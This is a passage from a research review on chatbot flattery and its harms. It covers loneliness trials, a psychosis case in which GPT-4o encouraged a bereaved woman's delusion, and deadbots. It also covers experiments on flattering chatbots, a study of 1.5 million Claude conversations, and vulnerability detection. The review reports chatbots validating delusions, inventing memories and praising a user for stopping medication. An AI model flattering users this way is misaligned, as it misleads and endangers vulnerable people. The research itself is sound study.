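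The warmer versions made people feel more understood than the colder ones did, by 10 points on a 100-point scale, and sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points. They also made people want AI companionship more in future, but had no discernible effect on loneliness, social connection, depression or anxiety. Attachment was strongest with a moderately warm version, and the warmest was less popular. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a warmer version rather than a colder one, one more person developed this pattern.

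A chatbot can be warm in this way without flattering the user. It could tell jokes, claim to have missed her and still say that her plan was a bad one. A representative sample of the population also contains few severely isolated people, so an average effect near zero could hide a real effect on them.

### Comfort now and loneliness later

Some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness, usually over short periods. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people's loneliness scores fell by about 7.6 points after a session with a companion chatbot, from a starting average of 36.6. Over the week, loneliness also declined in a control condition, perhaps because the study's daily check-ins felt caring in themselves. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness after using a chatbot. Attributing that fall to the chatbot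 would require a comparison group, since loneliness also fell slightly in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

The immediate comfort of talking to a chatbot is probably real but may not last. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, the psychologist Li (2025) assigned 296 first-term university students to text a chatbot, text an unfamiliar fellow student, or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot, Sam, listened, validated feelings and checked in on the student. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after journaling, but by the end only those who had texted another student were less lonely. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but Li suggests that it couldn't give students the chance to offer support in return.

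*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a smaller trial, compared a companion chatbot with word games over three weeks. It tested whether the chatbot would help or harm people's relationships, and whether the effect would differ for those who most wanted to connect with others. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships among the 183 participants. People with a stronger wish to connect saw the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with others. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

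Long-term studies follow people who chose to use chatbots, so they have the same problem as the results about heavy use. The psychologists Dunnigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia four times in a year, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Their paper, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, reports that increased social use of chatbots predicted more loneliness when they measured it with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

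*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more engaged with chatbots at the second survey had lower well-being, even after accounting for their well-being a year earlier, and spent less time with others in person. The researchers think that chatbots displace human company. This is plausible, but they measured time with others only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbot use or isolation came first. The same pattern would appear if people whose closest friends had moved away during the year felt worse and turned to chatbots. The association between chatbot engagement and well-being that ran through reduced human contact was also very small, at about 0.02 standard deviations.

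### Are isolated people harmed more?

An earlier study by the same Stanford laboratory comes closer to comparing isolated people with others. It surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users, according to ICT&health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. Isolation appears to make companion use more harmful, but, as with any such survey, the people who turned to a chatbot for support may already have been the worst off.

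On the other hand, if chatbots make people lonelier by replacing time with friends, isolated people have less of that time to lose. Dunn, who supervised Li's trial, says in UBC's account that students have many opportunities to meet people and that chatbot companions might be valuable to more isolated people, such as elderly adults. An isolated user might therefore get more comfort from a chatbot than other people do, but also be more easily misled by it. A study that measured only loneliness would detect the comfort but not whether the chatbot had misled anyone.

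The French data may settle part of this. AEA RCT Registry's *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* describes a plan to record loneliness and AI use at the start, so the researchers could compare the effect in people who began lonely with the effect in everyone else. If 12,365 people took part and half began lonely, the standard error of the difference between groups would be about 0.04 standard deviations, by the formula given earlier. The trial could then reliably detect a difference of about 0.1. A trial with 981 people would have a standard error of 0.13 and could reliably detect only a difference more than three times as large.

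No trial described here varied flattery itself. Sam validated feelings, Kirk and colleagues varied warmth, and the French participants used whatever chatbot they liked. The finding that a month of personal AI conversations can make people lonelier is fairly strong, but it is still a guess that flattery is the reason or that isolated people suffer most from it.

### A woman looking for her brother

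The most detailed published account of a bereaved user is also a case of psychosis. In *You're Not Crazy*, the psychiatrist Joseph Pierre and three colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, describe a 26-year-old medical professional whose brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. She had worked with language models and understood how they work, but had never used a chatbot. After being on call and missing 36 hours of sleep, she began using GPT-4o for various tasks, including trying to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find".

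She spent another sleepless night on the search. She gave the chatbot more details about her brother, pressed it to "unlock" information and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy". It warned her that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also gave her a long list of traces he had left online, and told her about emerging "digital resurrection tools" that she could use to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it assured her that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

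The chatbot's warning did not strictly contradict its encouragement. It denied that her brother's mind had survived but supported her belief that he had left something for her to find, which was the belief that was growing. A reply that dealt with her grief might have acknowledged how much she missed him and asked when she had last slept.

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and speaking rapidly. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Her doctors stopped her stimulant, phased out her antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions resolved, and she went home after seven days.

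She had several risk factors besides grief. She took methylphenidate, a stimulant, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, had a history of depression and anxiety, and described a lifelong tendency towards magical thinking. She had no history of psychosis or mania and no recorded family history of either. Pierre and colleagues think she had either a brief psychotic disorder or a manic psychosis fuelled by lack of sleep. The death had occurred three years earlier, so grief may have influenced the content of her delusion more than it caused the delusion.

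Her relapse provides an unusual comparison because ChatGPT had by then moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". After she left hospital, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant and the antidepressant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and told it to act as a therapist. Three months after her first stay, she slept badly while travelling by air and again came to believe she was in contact with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She returned to hospital for three days.

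Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that the second episode arose largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, which supports the view that the chatbot's part in her illness was coincidental. But they conclude from the logs before the first episode that it clearly helped to form her delusions. ChatGPT could have contributed to the first episode even if it played little part in the second. Having already had a delusion about her brother, she may have needed less encouragement to have it again, and by then she was also back on a stimulant and off the antipsychotic. The relapse suggests that a less flattering model is not enough to protect someone who is already this vulnerable, but it can't show whether the first episode would have happened with such a model.

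### Chatbots that imitate the dead

The woman in this case was using an ordinary chatbot to look for her brother. Other people deliberately set up chatbots, known as griefbots or deadbots, to imitate someone who has died. The user supplies messages, recordings or a written description, and the language model replies in the dead person's manner.

Whether this is healthy depends partly on what mourning is for. One older view was that mourners must gradually let go of the dead. The theory of continuing bonds, which Dennis Klass and two colleagues set out in 1996, holds that many people keep up a relationship with the dead, for example by talking to a photograph, and that this can help them live with the loss. A deadbot could be another way to keep up that relationship, but unlike a photograph, it replies, and it can say things the dead person never said.

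Li and Lan (2026), in *Remember You*, interviewed 26 people in China who had used a deadbot for at least a month. At least 17 had used Doubao, a general-purpose chatbot, so a developer who never intended to offer a deadbot may still be providing one. Most said it brought relief. One woman had turned to it after a friend told her that what was done was done and she had to move on. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. When she talked to the deadbot, she felt her grandmother was forgiving her. "I know it is not real," she said, "but it made me feel so better."

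It is hard to say whether the message of forgiveness was flattery. It went beyond the facts, because no chatbot can know what her grandmother would have said. But she was not deluded, and the forgiveness may well have been good for her. A cautious chatbot could have comforted her without speaking for her grandmother by telling her that many people who care for the dying have such thoughts.

The interviews also contain some warning signs. Users left out unwelcome facts when they set up the imitation and corrected it when it sounded wrong. One woman told it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She might have been restoring her father's real manner or improving on it, and she admitted she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been. Edits like these can make a deadbot flattering even if the underlying model has no particular tendency to flatter.

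Another woman showed an old photograph to a chatbot imitating her grandmother. It replied with a story about a windy day when the woman, as a girl, had refused to wear her scarf and wrapped it around her grandmother's neck. She couldn't remember this and began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the chatbot had invented it. She could no longer ask her grandmother.

Li and Lan found that users were widely aware of the danger of relying too much on a deadbot, and that its mistakes helped them keep their distance. A reply that didn't fit their memories of the person who had died broke the illusion. If this is right, models with better memories may unintentionally remove some of this protection.

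None of this shows how often deadbots do harm. Li and Lan recruited people on social media sites where users discuss digital mourning, and included only those who had kept using a deadbot for at least a month, which excluded anyone who found the first conversation unbearable and stopped. Half of the 26 participants used a deadbot that imitated a grandparent. Only one had lost a romantic partner and none had lost a child, although these are the losses most likely to lead to prolonged grief. In this disorder, intense longing for the dead person continues to disable someone long after the death, for at least a year under the main American criteria. Li and Lan did not measure grief with a clinical scale. They suggest being concerned when a user has difficulty disengaging, keeps avoiding the reality of the loss or becomes emotionally dependent on the deadbot.

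Researchers have also begun to study more deliberate designs and clinical uses of deadbots. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) studies how people engage with what it calls "generative ghosts", and *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) considers the prospects, ethics and governance of using such imitations in treatment. A therapist could watch for the signs Li and Lan describe, which is one advantage over a private app. But the long-term clinical effects of deadbots are still unknown.

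### What a test on grief would compare

The evidence that flattery is especially harmful is considerably weaker for grieving people than for people prone to psychosis. Research on psychosis includes hospital records, chat logs and simulated patients with healthy controls, although none of these isolates the effect of flattery. The evidence on grief consists of the Pierre case, in which the effects of bereavement can't be separated from those of lost sleep and a stimulant, and interviews with people who mostly liked the chatbots they were using. The earlier findings that models agree more with sad users, and comply more with a simulated user who had lost her family, don't show how this behavior affects grieving people.

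To study how flattery affects grieving users, researchers could randomly assign recently bereaved people to an ordinary chatbot or to one that agrees less readily. Both chatbots should acknowledge people's feelings equally, so that any difference comes from flattery rather than coldness. A before-and-after study would not help much, because most people's grief eases with time and almost any chatbot would appear to work. To test whether grief changes the effect of flattery, the researchers would also need to give the same two chatbots to similar people who had not been bereaved.

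Studies comparing bereaved and non-bereaved users would need outcomes that make sense for both groups, such as depression, sleep and time spent with other people, because people who aren't bereaved can't be scored on grief. A separate comparison among bereaved people could use a clinical grief scale to see whether flattery does more harm to those at higher risk, such as people whose child has died. It would have to follow participants for more than a year after the death to tell prolonged grief from ordinary mourning.

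The most informative study of deadbots might compare two groups of mourners. One would talk to an imitation that keeps the dead person's faults and states plainly that it is a program, and the other to an imitation that adapts to whatever the mourner prefers. A third group could write letters to the dead person, to show whether getting a reply adds anything. The researchers would have to limit how far participants could edit the first imitation, since some might otherwise correct it until it flattered them too.

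## What flattery does to everyone else, and where most of the harm falls

Unlike the loneliness trials, several newer experiments varied how readily a chatbot agreed with people. They recruited ordinary adults rather than people known to be at risk, and found that flattery affected these adults too. The harms were much milder than psychosis but could reach far more people, so it isn't obvious whether at-risk or ordinary users bear more of the total harm.

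### Hearing that you were right in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues found a 49% gap between 11 models and human respondents. This appears to be a difference in percentage points, which makes it larger than it sounds. On 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, humans endorsed the asker's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position, while the models averaged about 87%, or 48 points higher. According to The Decoder, the gap ranged from 38 points for the least flattering model to 55 for the most. However, most of the models' replies took no clear position and were excluded, leaving the median model with only 885 that counted.

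The models also endorsed bad behaviour. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every post they chose, other users had judged the poster to be at fault. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Because this selection set the human rate at zero, even an honest disagreement with Reddit counted as flattery. In a third test, on problematic actions such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto new work, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear position.

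The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in the place of someone whom Reddit users had blamed for a quarrel, and read a reply that either endorsed or condemned their actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled one of their own real quarrels and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the preprint by Cheng and colleagues, the researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as the reverse.

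After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The differences were larger for imagined quarrels, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for making amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but the reply influenced their judgement just as much.

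The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral chatbot. Flattery may have made some participants surer that they were right, but condemnation may also have made the others less sure, and the results can't separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues left one out partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval.

### Three weeks of agreement

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral chatbot. Its main trial had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. For three weeks, participants talked to a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, one that challenged them or a neutral one, while a fourth group had no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had four conversations a week about questionable personal decisions, such as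 ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. A second model removed any validating language from the neutral version's replies.

People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends and family. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the chatbot than by the people in their lives, compared with only 0.13 points less in the flattered group. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers report a comparison only with the neutral chatbot, so it's unclear whether flattery made people less satisfied or neutral conversations made them more satisfied.

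In a shorter experiment, 592 people discussed a problem with a chatbot and then imagined raising it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had used the flattering chatbot expected that making themselves understood would take slightly more effort. They also felt more strongly, by 0.26 standard deviations, that they had already talked about the problem enough. This second effect may matter more than the difference in satisfaction. In the worked example of the man with a scientific discovery, a friend's doubts kept his confidence down. If he felt he had already discussed the idea enough with a chatbot, he might see his friend as often as before but not mention it, and so never hear those doubts.

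Three weeks of flattery had no clear effect on intellectual humility or emotional well-being compared with the neutral chatbot. In another experiment with 1,099 people, one flattering conversation about a quarrel didn't make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found came from the comparison chatbot condemning users, although the two teams measured different outcomes. But if people take neutral replies as approval, comparing flattery with a neutral chatbot will understate its effect.

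### Firmer and more extreme opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political opinions with 3,285 people. In the first, described by Hedrih (2026) in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, 1,083 Americans talked briefly to GPT-4o. For some, the chatbot affirmed their views on gun control, while for others it questioned those views or followed no special instructions. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. In the second experiment, people discussed abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5, and the third added Claude and Gemini.

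The flattering chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and the disagreeable ones did the opposite. Participants saw the flattering chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Flattery also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no clear effect on such self-ratings after three weeks, so the effect may fade quickly or depend on what the control group does.

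The third experiment tested two parts of flattery separately by having some chatbots give one-sided facts and others only validate the participant's opinion. The facts did more to change opinions, while the validation did more to make the conversation enjoyable. This fits the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, in which a chatbot could mislead people just by choosing which truths to report. Removing compliments could therefore make a chatbot less pleasant without doing much to protect users' judgement.

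### Whether anyone is resilient

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to flattery, not only people already known to be vulnerable. They tested whether demographics, personality and attitudes to AI changed how much flattery affected people, and found few differences. In one experiment, flattery made people with a positive attitude to AI especially sure that they were right. In another, it had more influence on people who thought the adviser was objective. That is what we would expect if discounting a chatbot's agreement protects people from it. But participants judged the adviser's objectivity only after reading its reply, so being convinced by the reply may have made them more likely to call the adviser objective.

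The three-week trial provides more direct evidence about isolated people. Flattery had no detectably different effect on the four main outcomes for people with weaker social networks, or for those who were more agreeable or trusted AI advice more. However, flattery had no clear average effect on three of those outcomes. Satisfaction with social interactions wasn't one of the four, so this result doesn't show whether flattery changed it more for isolated people.

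Both studies were also too small to rule out large differences between groups. In the live experiment on quarrels, the published margin of error implies a standard error of about 0.135 points for the average effect on willingness to make amends. The standard error for the difference between two equal halves of the sample would be twice that, 0.27 points, so the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.76 points or more. If flattery had reduced willingness by 0.87 points in one half and 0.11 in the other, the researchers would still have had about a one-in-five chance of missing the difference. They would usually have missed a smaller difference, such as 0.7 points against 0.28.

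The three-week trial had a similar problem. If its four groups were equal in size, it could reliably detect a difference in effect of about 0.43 standard deviations between people with weaker and stronger social networks. The average effect on people's preference for advice from the chatbot was 0.19 standard deviations. Even if that effect had fallen entirely on the half with weaker networks, the difference would have been only 0.38 standard deviations.

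An average effect also doesn't show that flattery affects everyone. Satisfaction with social interactions could be 0.19 points lower on average because everyone was slightly less satisfied, or because one person in ten was 1.9 points less satisfied and the others were unaffected. Ibrahim and colleagues write that flattery can affect "the median user", but a difference in averages can't show whether the median user was affected.

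Still, these experiments make it hard to argue that flattery harms only people who are ill. Resilient users can become surer of themselves and less willing to apologise after a few minutes of flattery. The experiments provide much less evidence on whether vulnerable users suffer more, because the traits the researchers report testing don't include a tendency to psychosis, a recent bereavement or lack of sleep.

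The harms also differ greatly in severity. A man who is half a point less willing to apologise to his brother may still apologise. The woman who searched for her brother through ChatGPT spent seven days in a psychiatric hospital. But Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor quarrels to avoid distressing participants, and gave each participant only one conversation. Someone who consults a flattering chatbot throughout a failing marriage might lose much more. No one has followed users for long enough to learn how often that happens.

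### Flattery in 1.5 million Claude conversations

A large sample of real conversations can show how often vulnerability and serious flattery occur, but not what happens to users afterwards. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest for signs that the user was vulnerable and for replies that could distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

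In about one conversation in 300, the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis or immediate danger. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential for distorted beliefs, meaning that Claude had confirmed a delusion or given fabricated information. Flattery was the most common way that replies could distort beliefs. Some replies agreed with users that they were being stalked, or answered claims of divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". The 0.076% is close to OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it is a share of conversations rather than users, and it is based on Claude's replies rather than users' symptoms.

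The more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. In conversations with that potential, more vulnerable users were also more likely to show signs of having adopted a false belief or acted in a way they regretted. Vulnerable users therefore seem both to receive more harmful replies and to be more affected by them. The signs of actual harm were even more strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority or being emotionally attached to it than with vulnerability. A user in a crisis who still regards the chatbot as a fallible program may therefore be at less risk than a calmer user who defers to it.

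These associations may be partly an artefact of the method, because the same model rated both vulnerability and potential harm from the same transcript. If a man says his family has hired people to follow him and Claude agrees, the same message makes him look vulnerable and Claude's reply look dangerous. Sharma and colleagues also studied each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether a user who seemed stable had been in crisis the night before.

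Even a strong association wouldn't mean that most harmful conversations involve vulnerable users. About 31,000 of the conversations, or 2%, showed moderate or severe vulnerability. If these were ten times as likely as the others to contain replies that could distort beliefs, they would still make up less than a fifth of the conversations with such replies. To make up half, they would have to be about 47 times as likely.

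In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Anthropic reports that the ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's advice or adopted its moral judgements and regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, and later said things like "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them continued to rate the conversations favourably. A developer who relies on user ratings may therefore detect bad advice on relationships but reinforce replies that confirm delusions.

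Ordinary users also seem to reward flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that participants were 13% more willing to return to a flattering chatbot. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles, 54.6% preferred the flattering one. Training on real users' approval should therefore make a chatbot flatter nearly everyone, whereas the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation flattered only a susceptible few.

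### Many people at low risk

In the 1980s the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. His argument applies directly to these findings. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. A baby is much more likely to have it if the mother is over 40, but in the data he used, mothers under 30 had about half of the affected babies and mothers of 40 and over had only 13%, because the younger mothers had so many more babies.

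In *How many future dementia cases would be missed by a high-risk screening program?*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues followed a population for 29 years and found the same pattern for dementia. Most people who developed dementia had been at normal risk, and most people at high risk never developed it.

*Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* describes Rose's contrast between two approaches to prevention. A high-risk strategy identifies and protects the most susceptible people, while a population strategy tries to lower everyone's risk. The high-risk strategy is intuitively attractive because it focuses on the people who seem most likely to benefit. For chatbots, it would mean giving special protection to users who seem vulnerable, while the population strategy would mean reducing flattery for all users.

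Rose's argument also shows how a small average effect can cause serious harm. Suppose that satisfaction with social life follows a bell curve, and that people more than two standard deviations below the average, 2.3% of the population, are at risk of withdrawing from others altogether. If flattery lowers everyone's satisfaction by 0.2 standard deviations, about the difference in the three-week trial, the share below that line rises to 3.6%, or 13 more people in every thousand. These numbers are only illustrative, since real satisfaction scores don't follow a perfect bell curve. But the additional people would all have started close to the line. Even if flattery affected everyone equally, its worst results could therefore occur among people who were already somewhat vulnerable.

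### Dividing the harm between two groups

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how the total harm might divide between vulnerable and resilient users. Suppose that 1% of a million chatbot users are vulnerable and have a 20 in 1,000 chance of being harmed by flattery in a year. The others have a 1 in 1,000 chance.

There would then be 200 cases among the 10,000 vulnerable users and 990 among the 990,000 resilient users. Although each vulnerable user is 20 times as likely to come to harm, the vulnerable group accounts for only 17% of the cases.

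But the cases may not be equally grave. A typical case might be a psychotic episode among vulnerable users and a lost friendship among the others, and counting these equally would be misleading. If each case in the vulnerable group is ten times as grave, its 200 cases do as much harm as 2,000 of the milder ones, and the group bears about two thirds of the total harm (2,000 ÷ 2,990). The two groups would bear equal shares if each case in the vulnerable group were about five times as grave.

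In general, let *p* be the share of users who are vulnerable, *r* how many times as likely they are to come to harm, and *g* how many times as grave each of their cases is. Then

vulnerable users' share of the harm = *prg* ÷ (*prg* + 1 − *p*).

The result is very sensitive to all three numbers:

| Vulnerable users (*p*) | Relative risk (*r*) | Relative gravity (*g*) | Their share of cases | Their share of harm |
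|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 1% | 20 | 10 | 17% | 67% |
| 1% | 5 | 10 | 5% | 34% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 10 | 4% | 29% |
| 5% | 20 | 10 | 51% | 91% |

A gravity of ten may be much too low. If one in 200 cases among vulnerable users were a death, and a death counted as 2,000 times as grave as a lost friendship, the deaths alone would raise the average gravity to ten. But some of the gravest cases may occur among people nobody had recognised as vulnerable. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* applies Rose's argument to suicide, where focusing only on people with a high-risk profile may prevent fewer deaths than a broader approach. If that were also true of chatbots, cases in the two groups would be closer in gravity.

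### Why the choice of protection depends on missing numbers

Knowing which group bears more of the harm wouldn't be enough to choose between the two strategies, because a protective measure might be easier to apply to one group than the other. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population*, which compares the two strategies for smoking, concludes that the best choice depends on the disease, how its risk factors are distributed and how much a measure is likely to reduce them.

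Suppose a developer could choose between two measures for the same million users. A general measure would cut everyone's risk by 20%. A targeted measure would cut risk by 60% for half of the vulnerable users and wouldn't help anyone else. If each case among vulnerable users is ten times as severe as a mild case, the two measures prevent nearly the same amount of harm, equivalent to 598 mild cases for the general measure and 600 for the targeted one.

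If the vulnerable users' cases were only five times as grave, the general measure would do better, preventing the equivalent of 398 mild cases to the targeted measure's 300. The targeted measure would prevent more if they were twenty times as grave, by 1,200 to 998. The choice would also change if the targeted measure reached a quarter of vulnerable users instead of half, or if reducing flattery helped them more than it helped others.

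None of these numbers is known for chatbots. The share of vulnerable users depends on the definition. The Claude study doesn't provide that share because it measured signs of vulnerability in conversations, and one person in a crisis might have dozens of conversations in a week. To measure the relative risk, researchers would have to follow vulnerable and resilient users with similar patterns of use, give some in each group a less flattering chatbot, and record how many came to harm.

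The side effects of each measure are uncertain too. *Combating Disease Mongering* points out that Rose himself worried about exposing a whole population to a measure's side effects when each person has only a small chance of benefiting. A chatbot that agrees less might discourage some people who need encouragement, and even a small loss of encouragement could add up across 990,000 resilient users. A targeted measure would spare most of them, but its side effects would fall on the vulnerable users it was meant to help and on anyone it wrongly treated as vulnerable.

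Better data could settle most of these questions, but not how to weigh a psychotic episode against a lost friendship. Two people could agree on every measured risk and still choose different protections because one cares more about preventing the worst outcomes.

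## Can a model tell who is vulnerable?

A targeted measure can help only the vulnerable users a developer identifies. Some users will say they are at risk. For the rest, a system would have to estimate their risk from what they write or do, which is known as vulnerability inference.

### What a chatbot has to go on

Disclosure is the easiest signal to read. A user who writes that she has bipolar disorder and hasn't slept since Tuesday has told the chatbot most of what it needs to know. But people can only disclose what they know, and most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis were in their first episode, so many of them probably had no psychotic diagnosis to mention. Kempermann and colleagues also found that when highly vulnerable users do explain their situation, the advice they get is only somewhat safer.

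A user's beliefs are a less certain guide to vulnerability. A chatbot can safely treat the claim that aircraft are stealing a user's thoughts as false, but it can't rule out that a colleague is reading the user's emails, because some colleagues do. A user who asks only a practical question may not state the belief at all.

Changes over time may reveal more than any single message. Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, argue that risk often builds up over days or weeks without a clear tipping point. They want researchers to track how certain a user becomes and whether the user still considers contrary evidence. This compares people with their own past, so a man who has always been devout wouldn't stand out for it. But a religious conversion or a new love affair might still look much like the start of an illness.

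The hours and pattern of use are a chatbot's closest substitute for observing a user's sleep. Messages at 1, 3 and 5 in the morning show that the user was awake at those times, but not whether she was manic, working a night shift or feeding a baby. If a user lies awake without opening the app, the chatbot has no record of it.

Stored memories can help a chatbot connect facts that mean little separately, such as a death in the family in March and a run of sleepless nights in May. They also go out of date, since a depression recorded last year may have lifted. And a chatbot may use them badly. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, memories made GPT-4o more willing to grant risky requests.

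Better software may not overcome all these limits. "We cannot reliably read a person's mental state from a transcript," Morrin and colleagues write. Two people can use similar words in very different states. Some of the highest-risk patients say the least, while others whose speech is disorganised may be no danger to anyone. Distress may also be the wrong thing to look for. In the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, signs of actual harm were more strongly associated with treating Claude as an authority than with vulnerability. A detector built to find distress would miss a calm user who defers to the chatbot on everything.

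### Detecting a state or labelling a person

A system can look for signs of vulnerability in the current conversation, such as a plan to stop taking medication, or it can label the user, for example as prone to psychosis. Anyone who reads the conversation can check for such signs, and the system need not keep a record of them after the conversation ends. A label needs more evidence because it is a claim about the person, and a wrong label can affect every later reply.

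Anthropic's system for detecting suicide and self-harm risk is of the first kind. It is meant to flag fiction about these subjects and people asking how to help somebody else, as well as people who are at risk themselves. A flag therefore shows that a conversation has touched on suicide or self-harm, not that the user is at risk. It would be a mistake to count these flags as vulnerable people or to store them as facts about the users.

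Many of the vulnerabilities in this report are lasting traits, and a model that detects only a user's current state can't find them until they show in the user's messages. A man with a family history of psychosis who is well today will write like anyone else. By the time his messages reveal a delusion, a flattering chatbot may have been encouraging it for weeks.

### Asking the model to assess the user first

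A developer could instruct a model to assess the user before each reply. Aquilina and colleagues tried this on the four open models in their simulations, which had done much worse with deluded users than GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The model first rated the user's distress in some conversations and judged whether the user held a delusion in others. The researchers then added this assessment to the instructions for the reply. In some versions, the model also wrote itself a recommendation on how to respond.

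Rating distress cut the odds of a more harmful reply by 64% when the user was only distressed, but by about 3% when the user also had a delusion. The table shows the average results for deluded users. The first column of figures shows how far the model validated the delusion, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the second shows how often it suggested help once the user was in danger.

| What the model did before replying | Validation of the delusion | Suggested help |
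|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 | 36% |
| Assessed distress | 0.83 | 38% |
| Assessed distress and wrote a recommendation | 0.75 | 43% |
| Assessed delusion | 0.66 | 39% |
| Assessed delusion and wrote a recommendation | 0.60 | 45% |

Assessing delusion and adding a recommendation worked best, and only this combination clearly reduced validation of the delusion. The open models still did far worse than GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which together averaged 0.03 and 98% without any assessment. As they improved, the open models also became more dismissive of deluded users' feelings. The simulated users reacted to each reply, so the conversations diverged, and the instructions alone don't explain the differences.

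The results are weak partly because a model can identify a danger and still give an unsafe reply. In one conversation, a simulated 61-year-old widow said she had stopped taking her blood pressure medication to see what would happen. Qwen's private assessment included her intention to die, but its reply praised the courage of letting go. She had no delusion, so this failure occurred even in the easier condition.

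Recommendations based on distress alone also rarely addressed users' delusions. One simulated student hadn't eaten for three days and wrote that the only real thing was the screen. Llama 3.1 8B's recommendation for its own reply was to listen, validate his emotions and encourage him to seek help if necessary, which is reasonable advice for a sad student. The reply then told him not to worry about his physical hunger. Only 3.7% of the distress-based recommendations for deluded users included any term related to delusion.

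The assessments of delusion were themselves unreliable, and the models failed in opposite directions:

| Model | Messages without a delusion that it flagged | Messages with a delusion that it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11% | 16% |
| Qwen3 30B | 3% | 21% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1% | 80% |

Some of these errors may come from the labels rather than the models. The researchers labeled a message delusional if they had prompted the simulated user to be deluded. Two raters with clinical psychology training agreed only moderately with those labels, so some of the messages OLMo missed may have contained no visible delusion.

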